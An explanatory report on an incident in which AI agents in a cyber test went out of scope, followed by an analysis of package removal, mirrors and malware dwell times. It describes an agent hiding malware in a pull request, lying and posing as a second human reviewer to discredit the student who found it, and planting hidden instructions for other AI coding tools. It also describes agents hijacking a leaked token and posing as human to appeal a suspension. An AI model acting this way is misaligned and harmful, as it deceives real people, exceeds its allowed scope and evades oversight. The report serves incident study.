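Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for projects to work on in the last week of July when he came across the agent's pull request. He warned on the project's page that the pull request contained hidden malware. Reuters later identified and interviewed him for a story that Carrier Management republished (2026).

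Demir ran the suspicious code in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of his computer. This briefly gave the agent control inside the container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent explored it, tried to keep its access and watched for GitHub credentials. The agent obtained none, and AISI found no evidence that it escaped the container.

On the project's page, the agent denied everything. It then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to say she had reviewed the code and found it harmless. It also edited its earlier posts, described the malware as an accident and replaced it with a new version.

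Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He had good evidence, but two apparently independent programmers were giving him detailed explanations of why he was wrong. He asked Claude, Anthropic's public chatbot, to check his conclusion, and then stood by it. He believed his opponent was human because "it was clearly lying to me". He learned that it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him.

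The maintainer agreed with Demir and closed the pull request for security reasons, so the project's users had nothing to remove.

Demir publicly identified the malware before the maintainer made the final decision. AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching it, but nobody can know what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning. GitHub also holds contributions from newcomers for extra approval, and according to Pignati this delay made a difference. It gave people more time to look at the code, though someone still had to recognise the malware.

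Human review worked in this case, but it may work less well when agents can imitate what reviewers rely on. Maintainers often judge a stranger's code partly by the contributor's history and by what other users say about it. Gooding points out that an agent can fabricate both. The agent's second account was a fairly crude attempt at this, but it still made the person who had found the malware doubt himself. Gooding adds that overstretched projects may struggle if agents do this in many repositories at once.

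### The shutdown

AISI learned of the attack through its own security monitoring, not from GitHub or Demir. On the morning of July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI also suspended its staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

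The response to the alert was quick, but agents had been acting out of scope since July 25. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general, and nothing checked the agents' actions in real time. AISI says monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

### What the agents left for others

Ending a run stops the agent but does not delete what it has published. The accounts, repositories and messages are on other companies' servers and can still affect whoever finds them.

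In the main run, the agent opened an issue, which is a public bug report, in a second project called myPhotos. The issue contained hidden instructions for AI coding tools to download and run a script. Programmers commonly ask such tools to read an issue and propose a fix. A developer could have done this long after the run ended, and the tool might then have followed the instructions if the script was still available. Demir found this issue too. The agent also left a false notice for the next AI tool, claiming that its pull request had already been approved and only needed to be merged.

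Other material left on GitHub took effect without anyone reading it. In a separate run, according to Chaos Labs, Mythos 5 created 145 repositories and 33 releases on GitHub. GitHub's Dependabot service, which checks projects for outdated components, automatically processed some of these repositories, and the agent's code ran in at least 53 of its containers. GitHub designed these containers to handle untrusted code, and AISI found no sign that the agent's code had escaped from them.

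During the same run, the agent put an access token for its GitHub account in a public file. AISI had isolated the runs from one another, but all of them had access to the internet, and agents in other runs found the token and took over the account. Some thought the account belonged to a competitor, while others recognised that it belonged to another copy of themselves. They used a shared repository as a message board, where one agent asked the others not to use up the account's quota and to post any flags they found so that future agents could see them. Any stranger who found the token could also have used the account.

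GPT-5.6 Sol also found the token. It used the account, signed up with outside network services and made a malicious server on its test machine reachable from the internet. It therefore went out of scope partly by using resources that another developer's model had left behind. GitHub eventually suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

The exchange was small compared with one in another July test, in which, by Redwood Research's count, about 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. But even a few leftovers undermine the assumption that each run starts fresh. An agent that finds a ready-to-use account doesn't have to create one, the step that took up most of Mythos 5's time in the PyPI case. AISI also couldn't remove the leftovers without GitHub's help.

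### Limited effects and a narrow margin

AISI said in August that its investigation had not identified any resulting real-world harm. Outside the test, however, the agents had deceived real people, put malicious repositories on GitHub, and run code in Demir's container and on GitHub's machines. AISI acknowledges limited real-world effects in contained circumstances in its technical report. Chaos Labs therefore takes the August statement to mean only that AISI knew of no further damage from these actions.

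By October the wording was firmer, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) stated that the incident had caused no real-world harm. AISI had by then contacted the people affected and may have learned more from them. But in August it did not know whether anyone had opened the two messages that carried malware, and unless it has since found out, the earlier wording is safer. Both statements also omit smaller harms, such as the time Demir and the maintainer spent dealing with the attack.

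AISI also said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, not a reliable technical barrier. This fits the main run. If Demir had run the code directly on his computer, the agent might have reached his files and any credentials stored there. If the second account had persuaded him to withdraw his warning, the maintainer would have had to recognise the malware alone, against the apparent advice of two other programmers.

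Two details make the margin look somewhat wider. Earlier versions of the malware could have worked on real machines, but the last one depended on an address inside the cyber range and would have failed anywhere else. Accepting the change also would not have infected the program's ordinary users at once. The project would first have had to publish a new release, and someone might have noticed the malware in the meantime.

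The margin was also wider for the code that ran in Dependabot's containers, because the barrier there was technical and worked every time without anyone having to be suspicious. The maintainer of myNetwork had no comparable protection.

### Whether the result was surprising

AISI wrote that the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated, but Simon Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents started attacking real targets, given the open internet access and the disabled filters.

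Willison's criticism of AISI is persuasive. It explains why an attack on outsiders was possible and why AISI should have planned for one, and the institute concedes that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. But the configuration does not fully explain why this agent invented a colleague to discredit a student, since all 122 runs had internet access and AISI found out-of-scope actions in only 10 of them.

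The security expert Bruce Schneier puts more weight on the instructions, which AISI published in full. He thinks the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people, and AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to.

The loophole is real, but the agent's conduct suggests that the episode was not just a misunderstanding of the rules. It hid the malware, disguised its two accounts as separate people and rewrote its earlier posts when Demir exposed it. The agent may have done all this as part of the game, since it had concluded that everyone involved was simulated. But its evidence for that was very weak, and the people it deceived had no way of knowing that they were in a test.

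## What removing a package undoes and what it leaves behind

PyPI and RubyGems deleted the harmful packages they found, and GitHub suspended an account that agents in AISI's test had shared. Removing a package stops strangers from finding it on the registry. But copies may exist elsewhere, and removal doesn't undo what the code did on machines that already ran it.

### Three classes of harm

Removal undoes harm if the harm ends when the item leaves its original source, without anyone having to do anything else. For example, after PyPI removed mlflow-ui, the package no longer threatened developers who might have installed it from there the next day. Harm is repairable if it outlasts the removal but someone can restore what was there before, for example by replacing a stolen password or rebuilding a machine. Harm is irreversible if no removal, repair or replacement can undo it.

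The US standards body NIST once used a similar scale. Revision 2 of its incident-handling guide, SP 800-61 (reprinted in Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61*), grades incidents by how hard they are to recover from. Recovery is "regular" if the organisation can predict how long it will take and already has the resources, "supplemented" if it can predict the time but needs more resources, and "extended" if it can't predict the time and needs outside help. An incident is "not recoverable" if, for example, someone has stolen sensitive data and posted it publicly.

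"Not recoverable" corresponds closely to irreversible harm, and the other three grades mostly rank repairable harm by how much effort the repair takes. But NIST designed the scale for an organisation deciding how to use its own staff, while harm from a public package affects many parties at once. After the PyPI incident, the security vendor had a database to secure, but Anthropic had little of its own to recover. The scale also has no separate grade for harm that ends when someone else deletes a file.

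In 2025, NIST replaced the guide with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. NIST explains that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication. The new revision focuses on general risk management, so the four grades are useful for comparison but are no longer current guidance.

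### Deleting and yanking

Registries have two main ways to withdraw a package. Deletion removes it from the registry's index, so installers can't find it. Yanking marks a version so that installers normally skip it, but keeps the files for projects that already depend on them.

Yanking exists because deletion can break other people's software. In July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites, a Python package, deleted the project to get rid of its "critical" label, without realising that this would also delete all the earlier releases. PyPI's administrators had to restore the project by hand. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, lists this among several deletions that caused widespread breakage.

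Many registries therefore restrict what owners can delete, although administrators can usually still remove malware. These restrictions apply to a test agent that publishes a package from its own account, because the registry treats the agent as the package's owner. Woodruff and Challande point out that an owner who can delete without restriction can also hide what they did, which makes it harder for outsiders to investigate.

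### Registry by registry

PyPI lets owners delete their packages at any time. Woodruff and Challande proposed barring deletions more than 72 hours after upload, but withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because a formal enhancement proposal might not be the right way to change PyPI's policy. After a deletion, installers can no longer find the package by name. A user's question, *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*, shows that PyPI warns owners that anyone else can then take the name. Nobody can reuse an old file name, however.

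When PyPI's administrators remove a package as malicious, they routinely block its name, according to *Lock the Ghost* (2026), an article by CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team. If they blocked the name mlflow-ui, no one can publish another package under it to target developers whose instructions still include it.

A deleted package's files stay on PyPI's storage servers, and anyone who has a file's direct address can still download it. In *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*, Marshall (2026) reports recovering 678,376 files from 150,868 deleted packages. The files contained 190 different passwords, keys and other secrets that still worked. PyPI told Marshall that it erases stored files only when someone reports personal data in them, and that deletion has limited effect anyway because mirrors continuously archive the code.

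At a conference in 2026, PyPI's security engineer estimated that PyPI held roughly 36 terabytes of live package files and another 36 left over from deleted releases and abandoned uploads, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Most of the leftover files are presumably harmless, since owners delete packages for many reasons.

People sometimes download deleted files. CERT.at counted more than 1,000 downloads of the last version of umap, a legitimate package, in early 2026, about two months after its owner had removed it. Most came from projects that still pointed to the old file. For most of the other removed packages it checked, CERT.at found only a few downloads, often by mirroring tools, so it suspects the problem is small in practice. It still argues that files removed for security reasons should not stay available through the same channel, and that researchers could get them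 from a separate place with some protection against accidental use. This seems right, because none of the usual reasons for keeping old releases requires PyPI to serve known malware from its ordinary servers.

Yanking would be a poor response to malware on PyPI. PyPI's *Yanking* explains that an installer ignores a yanked release unless it is the only one that matches the exact version a user has asked for. A project that specified the harmful version would keep receiving it.

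**npm** lets owners withdraw, or "unpublish", a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and have had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Unpublishing deletes the entry and the file, so even a request for the exact version fails, and the owner can't undo it. Nobody can ever reuse the same name and version number together, and if every version is gone, nobody can publish new versions under that name for 24 hours. If a package doesn't meet the conditions, its owner can only deprecate it, which adds a warning but leaves it available to install.

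Without the rule on version numbers, someone could publish different code as version 1.1.0 of a withdrawn package, and a developer who had checked the original 1.1.0 might install the replacement without noticing.

**RubyGems** uses "yank" for what other registries call deletion. The command removes a version from the index and, since April 2015, deletes its file as well. Nobody can then install that version, even by requesting it exactly. Owners can yank a version themselves only in the first 30 days after publishing it, and after that they have to ask the support team. A maintainer called rubyFeedback (2024) complained about this limit in *Versions published more than 30 days ago cannot be deleted*. The official guide does not address whether a stranger can take over the name.

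When RubyGems yanked one of the packages that OpenAI's agents had uploaded, it removed the file as well as the listing. But RubyGems warns that it notifies several hundred outside services whenever someone publishes a package. Some of those services may have fetched the agents' packages before RubyGems removed them. RubyGems also advises owners to change any password they upload by accident, even if they yank the package immediately.

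**crates.io** is the registry for packages, called crates, in the programming language Rust. Yanking a version there does not delete it, according to Rust's *cargo-yank(1)*. Projects that already have the version in a lock file, which lists the exact versions they use, can still install it, and anyone can download it directly. Unlike PyPI's, the standard installer for crates.io returns an error when a new project requires exactly the yanked version.

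Since early 2025, crates.io has also let owners delete crates. According to Bieniek (2025) in *crates.io*, owners can delete a crate within 72 hours of publishing it. After that, they can delete it only if it has a single owner, fewer than 500 downloads for each month since publication, and no other crates that depend on it. Woodruff and Challande's comparison of registries predates this change and lists crates.io as not allowing owners to delete crates. Other people can apparently register a deleted crate's name, since Rust developers discussed how to handle such cases in *Yanking a crate better than deleting it*.

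The registry's own team can delete malicious crates without meeting these conditions. In December 2025 it removed finch-rust (28 downloads) and sha-rust (153 downloads) but kept the files for analysis, according to the Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2025).

A more recent attack on crates.io shows the value of keeping old files. On August 20, 2026, the Rust security team learned of a malicious crate, then found that someone had republished the popular crate arrayref with a dependency on it. The attacker had also yanked arrayref's most recent good versions. *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026) reports that the team removed the bad version and reversed the yanks, and did the same for two other crates by that author. The team could restore the good versions easily because yanking hadn't deleted them. Restoring them doesn't undo the harm from installs of the bad version before its removal.

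**Maven Central**, the main registry for Java, is the strictest of the six. Owners can neither delete nor yank a release, according to Woodruff and Challande. A harmful release therefore stays available, including to people who request that exact version, unless the registry's administrators intervene.

The programming language Go has no central registry to which developers upload packages. Developers publish code in their own repositories, and Go's tools normally fetch it through the **Go module mirror**, which Google runs. The mirror stores copies so that other people's software still builds if a repository changes or disappears.

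The same arrangement can preserve malware. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025), a report for the security company Socket, describes a malicious package that imitated BoltDB, a database tool. The real BoltDB has 8,367 other Go packages that depend on it. The malicious version stayed available through the mirror for years, unnoticed. Go's official *Vulnerability Report* (2025), published a day after Boychenko's, lists every version as affected and none as fixed, so users could not solve the problem by updating. Deleting the source repository would not have solved it either, because the mirror held its own copy.

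| Registry and action | New installs | Installs of the exact version | Reuse of the name | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, deletion | Stop | Stop, except where a project has the file's direct address | Open to others after an owner's deletion, usually blocked after malware | Stay on PyPI's storage servers |
| PyPI, yanking | Normally skip the version | Continue | Owner keeps the name | Stay |
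| npm, unpublishing | Stop | Stop | After 24 hours, but never with an old version number | npm deletes its copy |
| RubyGems, yanking | Stop | Stop | Not covered in the guide | RubyGems deletes its copy |
| crates.io, deletion | Stop | Stop | Apparently possible | Team may keep malicious files for analysis |
| crates.io, yanking | Stop for new projects | Continue for projects with a lock file | Owner keeps the name | Stay |
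| Maven Central | Continue, as owners cannot delete or yank | Continue | Owner keeps the name | Stay |
| Go mirror, after deletion at the source | Can continue | Can continue | Depends on who controls the repository's address | Mirror can keep its copy |

### Copies beyond the registry's control

Deleting a package from a registry does not delete the copies others have made. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, an older post that partly predates the current rules, describes anything published there as "irreversibly public". At the time, several thousand mirrors copied each new package within two or three seconds. npm tells the mirrors when it deletes something, but it cannot make them delete their copies.

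On those figures, a registry would have to act within seconds to stop its mirrors from copying a malicious package. PyPI quarantined mlflow-ui within 18 minutes, which is fast for a malware report but probably too slow to stop every mirror from copying it.

PyPI's mirrors do not receive a formal notice of removals, according to *IntelliRadar* (2024). Its researchers collected reports of malicious packages, looked for those packages in popular mirrors, including ones run by Tsinghua University and the Chinese companies Tencent and Aliyun, and found over 1,000. Users had downloaded one of the packages more than 600 times from mirrors alone, and PyPI's removal of it made no difference to those users.

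The count does not measure what share of removed malware survives, and other research suggests that much of it does not survive. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) checked 14 mirrors and found that 70 versions of 37 malicious packages were in none of them. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) describes an attempt to collect as many known malicious packages as possible from 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems and from other sources. It obtained 9,141 of 23,730, or 39%. Mirrors synchronise at different intervals, so whether any one package survives is partly luck.

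Copies also build up inside companies. Many companies run a cache, which saves each package the first time an employee or a build system requests it and supplies the saved copy from then on. The cache can keep supplying a package after the registry deletes it, until the company finds the copy and clears it. Container images also hold copies, because each image bundles a program with the packages it needs, and every machine that starts the image gets the same bundle. If a harmful package was present when the company built an image, it stays in use after the registry removes it, until someone rebuilds the image without it and replaces the running copies.

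On GitHub, anyone can fork a repository, which makes a separate copy under their own account. Deleting the original repository does not normally delete other people's forks. Closing a pull request doesn't delete the proposed code either, and it usually stays readable on the project's page. When the maintainer of myNetwork refused the agent's malicious change, the refusal protected the project's users but did not by itself remove the code from public view.

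Some people archive deleted packages on purpose. *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions* is a discussion thread about one such archive, whose team wanted to flag packages with known security flaws. According to one reply, PyPI doesn't log why it deleted a package, and malware almost never has an entry in the standard catalogue of flaws. So a team that keeps an archive to help people whose software has stopped working can't easily tell an abandoned package from a malicious one.

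Most of what remains can be cleaned up with some effort, since whoever holds a copy can delete it. But nobody has a list of the copies, so even if a registry finishes its own clean-up in minutes, it can't tell when the last copy is gone.

### Cases that are hard to classify

**A copied key** is repairable, with some work, if the owner replaces it. Replacing the key makes the copy useless, however long it would otherwise have stayed valid, while removing the package leaves the copy working. After attackers used a leaked token to publish malicious versions of the Python packages litellm and telnyx, PyPI worked with the maintainers to remove the releases and rotate tokens. When owners only delete, exposed secrets can keep working, as Marshall found.

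Rotating a stolen key can't reverse what someone has already done with it. In the PyPI case, new credentials could keep Mythos 5 out of the vendor's database, but the model had already accessed it. Stealing a key and using it are therefore best classed separately.

**Private data** can't be made private again once an outsider has read it. A company can replace a leaked password but not a customer's medical history. Test agents are, in theory, a partial exception. If the only copy of the data an agent read is in the developer's logs, the developer could delete it, and the data might then be nearly as private as before. The affected company would have to trust that the logs held the only copy and that no employee had read them, because it couldn't check either itself.

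Wiping and rebuilding a machine that ran the code fixes the machine itself, and the work can take anywhere from almost no time to weeks. Removal nearly undoes the harm when the machine is disposable, like the container in which Demir ran the agent's malware, but not when it is a company's main server.

Wiping a disk removes the malware, but before the wipe an attacker may have sent files elsewhere or used a stolen password to enter a second machine. In its guidance for engineers, Google treats recovery from an attack as different from recovery from an ordinary outage, particularly when an attacker is still active. Of the 15 hosts that ran mlflow-ui, only one appears to have leaked credentials that gave access to other systems.

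A maintainer's lost week is irreversible in the strict sense. The agent's developer could compensate the maintainer but could not give the week back. However, if every lost hour counts as irreversible harm, every incident causes some, and the category no longer distinguishes a tedious clean-up from a leak of private records.

It makes more sense to count the lost time as part of the repair and to ask who spent it. On that view, the RubyGems flood was repairable, but the registry's small team repaired a problem that OpenAI's agents had created. Such work may also lead a volunteer to quit, and a registry may not be able to replace that person.

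**A hidden instruction that another AI tool may have read** could belong to any of the three classes. The agent in AISI's test left such an instruction in a bug report for the project myPhotos. If GitHub or the project deletes the report before any tool reads it, removal undoes the harm completely. If a tool has read the instruction but not acted on it, closing the session may be enough, unless the tool has saved the text in notes it will read later. Once the tool has acted, the class depends on whether the action is easy to reverse, like a bad edit to a file, or hard to reverse, like sending a private file to a stranger.

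There is no public evidence that any tool followed that instruction. But other agents in the same test used a GitHub access token that one agent had left in public. Deleting the file would not have stopped agents that already had the token, but cancelling the token or suspending the account would have. As with a leaked key, cleaning up text that other AI systems may read therefore requires finding out which systems read it and what they did next, as well as taking it down.

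The evidence needed to classify a harm often does not exist. The Rust documentation warns that once a crate is public, its owner cannot determine whether anyone has copied a credential inside it. RubyGems faced a similar problem with the flaw that the agents had tried to exploit. It could not rule out theft because its logs were incomplete, so revoking every key of the affected type was sensible, even though people whose keys had not been stolen also had to replace them.

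## How long harmful packages stay available

The damage that remains after a package's removal depends heavily on its dwell time, which is the time from a harmful item's publication until nobody can obtain it from its original source. For a package, dwell time can reasonably end when ordinary installs fail. On PyPI, that may happen at quarantine, before anyone deletes the package. Copies on mirrors, or a file at its direct address, can remain available after that.

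### The parts of dwell time

Dwell time is the sum of three waits:

dwell time = (publication to detection) + (detection to report) + (report to removal)

The time it takes to discover a harmful package depends on who looks at new packages and how much the harmful code stands out. The time from discovery to report depends on the finder, who may report the package at once or study it first. The registry controls only the time from report to removal. An extra administrator at PyPI would shorten that time, but would do little about a package that nobody has noticed.

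Outsiders can rarely tell how long each step took, from upload to detection, from detection to report, and from report to removal. A registry records when a package was uploaded and first reported, but often only the finder knows when it was detected. PyPI therefore publishes two intervals, which in the litellm attack were 79 minutes from upload to first report and another 72 minutes to quarantine. Many academic studies measure only until someone discovers or publicly discloses the malware, not until it is removed. Two figures for how long malware "stays up" may therefore describe different periods.

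### The 2020 baseline

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) includes an early measurement of how long malicious packages stay available, based on 174 packages that attackers published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between November 2015 and November 2019. The team found 469 malicious packages in advisories and research blogs, but could still obtain the code of only these 174. They took upload dates from a service that tracks new releases, and disclosure dates from advisories and incident reports.

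On average, 209 days passed between a malicious package's upload and its disclosure, and the median was 67 days. The longest case lasted 1,216 days, and the shortest was minus one day, because a developer had repackaged code already known to be malicious. These figures don't strictly measure how long packages stayed available, because a registry can remove a package before anyone writes about it or leave it up for a while afterwards.

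The mean is three times the median because some packages went unnoticed for years. The median describes a typical package. Multiplying the mean by the number of packages gives the total time the malware went without public disclosure, about 36,000 package-days. If every package had lasted the median time, the total would have been under 12,000.

A survival curve shows the share of packages still available after each length of time, so it contains more information than the median or mean lifetime alone. The median is the time at which the curve falls to one half, and the mean is the area under the whole curve. Survival methods can also use packages that are still online when a study ends. Their total lifetimes are unknown, but they lasted at least until the study ended, and leaving them out would make the average too short.

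*Original Sin of npm* (2026) plots such curves for vulnerabilities in npm packages, which are usually accidental flaws rather than planted malware. Half of them had appeared in a public database about 71 months after the first vulnerable release. Malware is usually found much sooner, so this figure doesn't apply to it. The malware studies mostly give isolated points on a curve, such as the share of packages still undetected after two months.

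### Studies since 2023

*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* used download records for 861 malicious packages and found that 28% had gone undiscovered for more than two months. The longest undiscovered, pyscrapy, went five years. In the 2020 study, about half of the packages had gone more than two months without public disclosure. The difference may reflect better detection, but the two studies are not directly comparable because the later one covers only PyPI and took its discovery dates from a database.

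The same study measured a "residual period" from a package's discovery to its last download. This period exceeded two months in 40% of cases and was longer than the time before discovery in 72%. These figures probably don't mean that removal was very slow, because the last download of a deleted file can come long after ordinary installs have stopped working.

*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) describes an early scan of package registries that found 339 malicious packages nobody had reported before, 291 of them on RubyGems. By the time the study came out, the registries had removed 278 of the packages, but the other 61 were still available even though they had been reported. npm had removed only 19 of its 41.

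More recent scans of PyPI found fewer malicious packages still available. *MalGuard* (2025) covers all 64,348 packages uploaded between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025. Its researchers confirmed that 113 were malicious, or about one in 570, and PyPI had removed 109 of these when they last checked. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day scan of 91,949 packages that found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly one in 1,000.

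These scans show how common malware is among new uploads, but they are a poor measure of how long it stays available, because the researchers' own reports led to earlier removals. A simple average would also leave out the four packages that PyPI had not yet removed, although a survival curve could include them.

Malicious Go packages can stay available after their source repositories disappear. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) identified 2,289 malicious versions of Go packages from a 2025 campaign that copied the names of legitimate projects. The source repositories of 74 of these versions had disappeared from GitHub by June, but all 74 were still available from Google's mirror in July. Measuring availability only until the repository disappears would therefore underestimate how long people could download these packages.

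The mirror supplied at least 99.4% of the 1,586 versions whose repositories had disappeared by August. This is the paper's best-known figure, but it is less conclusive than the result for a smaller group of 74 versions. The researchers downloaded the 1,586 versions in July and checked GitHub in August, so some of the repositories may still have been online at the time of the download. For the 74, they checked GitHub before downloading. After they reported their findings, the Go team dealt with 1,377 of the versions.

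### How quickly PyPI acts on reports

PyPI has published several sets of figures on the last of the three waits. The first, in its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), is based on 1,303 email threads sent to its security address by mid-August 2023. Four administrators, mostly volunteers, dealt with most reports in under about eight hours and nearly all within a few days. PyPI measured from the first message in a thread to the last and left out seven cases that had taken more than 14 days. Leaving them out makes sense for tracking normal performance, since someone may have overlooked an email, but those seven cases matter most for a worst-case estimate.

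PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) reported that since August 2023, administrators had resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours. Handling a report usually took less than a minute once someone looked at it, so most of the delay was waiting for an administrator to become available. PyPI also found that the full time from a project's creation to its removal fell during 2024 from months and days to hours and minutes.

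The chart excludes nights and weekends because PyPI had no round-the-clock team, but it still includes one case that took 6,000 minutes, or just over four days, across the July 4 holiday weekend. Mythos 5 published its package on a Saturday, so a chart with the same exclusions would have omitted it, even though PyPI removed the package in under an hour.

In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) said it had processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24. A few complex cases took up to four days. The median processing time was therefore under four hours, but the mean could be anywhere between about three and 17 hours, depending on where the cases fall within those ranges.

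The figures are based on reports, and one package can receive several. PyPI received 13 about litellm alone. If PyPI counts each one separately, widely used packages weigh more heavily in the percentages, and administrators have good reason to deal with those packages first. An obscure package with a single report might wait longer than the percentages suggest.

The workload is also growing. In a 2026 conference talk, PyPI counted over 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's PyCon US, the main American Python conference. Automatic quarantine should help, particularly at weekends.

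### New names, hijacked packages and quiet code

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one. Less often, attackers add harmful code to a package that many people already use, typically with a maintainer's stolen password or token. Detection works differently in the two cases, so a single average of how long the packages stay available would not describe either case well.

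Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks of the second kind from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, with 41 malicious releases in total. The median release was online for 3.1 hours. Thirty-six were removed within a day, and the longest known exposure was two and a half days. The removal time of one release is unknown. Santos-Grueiro took the times from advisories and the affected projects' own accounts, since the registries no longer serve these releases.

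Users of a popular package notice when something breaks, and its maintainers notice a release they did not make, which probably explains much of how quickly hijacked releases are removed. The sample also makes removal look faster, because it includes only attacks with a public write-up and so leaves out hijackings that nobody noticed.

A harmful package can also go unnoticed under an established name. In the 2020 study, the package that went undisclosed for 1,216 days was rpc-websocket, an abandoned npm project that an attacker had taken over.

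A new package has no users or watchful maintainer, so its detection depends on scanners and on people who inspect new uploads. They catch conspicuous packages more easily. The RubyGems flood, for example, filled the registry with repetitive packages and drew a response within about a day. Packages that do little until someone installs them are harder to catch, and some do little even after installation. In 41% of the packages that Ohm and colleagues studied, the harmful code ran only under certain conditions, so a test run might have shown nothing unusual.

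The same study describes a well-documented case in which a harmful package went undetected for almost a year. On December 11, 2018, someone published jeilyfish on PyPI, which fetched a script for stealing login and encryption keys from Windows machines. On November 29, 2019, a second package appeared, python3-dateutil, which contained no malicious code of its own but referred to jeilyfish. Someone reported both packages on December 12, and PyPI deleted them the same day. PyPI's response statistics would have recorded this as a quick success, although jeilyfish had been available for a year and a day.

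*CHASE* mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024. People and machines downloaded it 37,100 times in that period. Downloads evidently don't lead to detection if nobody examines the package.

### Biases in the data

No dataset contains the malicious packages that nobody has found, and this is the most serious gap in the data. The 219 malicious packages that Guo and colleagues discovered in 2024 were missing from two standard databases, so any study based on those databases would have no dwell times for them. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) counts 20,481 malware entries for npm, 8,966 for PyPI and 813 for RubyGems in one such database, OSV. These totals depend on how hard people search as well as on how much malware there is. Undetected packages are also likely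 to stay available the longest, and leaving them out makes dwell times look shorter than they are.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Researchers need a surviving copy of a package to analyse its code, and they often have to get it from a mirror. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* explains that mirrors never receive a package if the registry removes it before they next synchronise. The shortest-lived packages are therefore the most likely to be missing. The 2020 study covers only 37% of the packages its researchers had identified, so its 209-day average may be too high for the malware known at the time. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

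**Database dates** can also mislead, because an entry's date is not necessarily the date the package was removed. OSV's *MAL-2026-7575* (2026) lists a package from the 2026 RubyGems uploads whose name ends in a ten-digit number. Read as a Unix timestamp (seconds since the start of 1970), the number gives 02:24 UTC on May 12, in the middle of the flood of uploads. The entry is dated July 7. Treating that date as the removal date would give a dwell time of 56 days.

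The true figure was probably much lower. If this package was among those RubyGems had removed by May 13, it was available for about a day. The entry was published on July 7, imported on July 9 and modified on July 23, but it does not record when the package went up or came down. OSV published its entry for another of the packages six minutes after this one, and both came from the same security company, so July 7 looks like the day somebody submitted a batch.

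Dates in the same database can also mean different things. OSV's entry for mlflow-ui is dated 16 minutes after the project's creation, so that date is close to the time of detection. Dates for the same package can also differ by months between databases. *IntelliRadar* compared its records with those of Snyk, a commercial database, and found 8,719 malicious npm packages that Snyk had recorded later, 6,340 of them by more than 100 days. A study's estimate of how long packages were available can therefore differ by months depending on which database it uses.

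Detection is also selective, because scanners tend to find packages that resemble earlier finds. The 6,320 distinct packages in *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* fall into just 116 groups with similar code. Attackers do reuse code, but a scanner trained on known malware would also produce this pattern if it missed everything else. Most of the packages (80%) appeared in only one source's reports. So little overlap between sources would normally suggest that many more packages remain to be found, but it could also arise if security firms watch different registries or don't share their findings.

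It is unclear how this affects test agents. An agent that writes its own code may produce something unlike the malware that scanners detect. The RubyGems packages were still conspicuous, and someone reported mlflow-ui within minutes, but we know of these packages partly because they were caught.

### What dwell times can bound

Once someone reports a test agent's package on PyPI, the registry will probably remove it within a day. In 2025, removal never took longer than four days after a report, but that maximum covers only one year, and a holiday weekend or a flood of reports could cause a longer delay. These figures may not hold for RubyGems, which has a different staff and different tools.

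There is no comparable limit for the time before a report. Published dwell times describe packages that someone eventually found. Suppose that people eventually find a share d of all harmful packages, and that S(t) is the share of those still available after time t. If the rest stay up, the share of all harmful packages still available is

d × S(t) + (1 − d)

If people eventually find 95% of harmful packages, the share still available never falls below 5%, even if the typical package disappears within an hour. Nobody knows what share people find, and more data on the packages they did find would not reveal it.

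A harmful package that has gone undetected for a long time is not necessarily about to be discovered. In the 2020 study, half of the packages were disclosed within 67 days. The mean was 209 days, so the other half must have averaged at least 351. Packages still undisclosed after 67 days therefore stayed undisclosed for at least another 284 days on average. A developer who learns of an old upload cannot assume that someone has already dealt with it.

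The chance that at least one harmful package stays available for long also depends on how many there are. About 8% of reports to PyPI in 2025 took more than a day to handle. If ten packages each had an independent 8% chance of taking that long, the probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. But packages from a single agent are seldom independent, because an administrator who finds one can look for others from the same account. A large, clumsily published batch may therefore be removed faster than ten unrelated packages.

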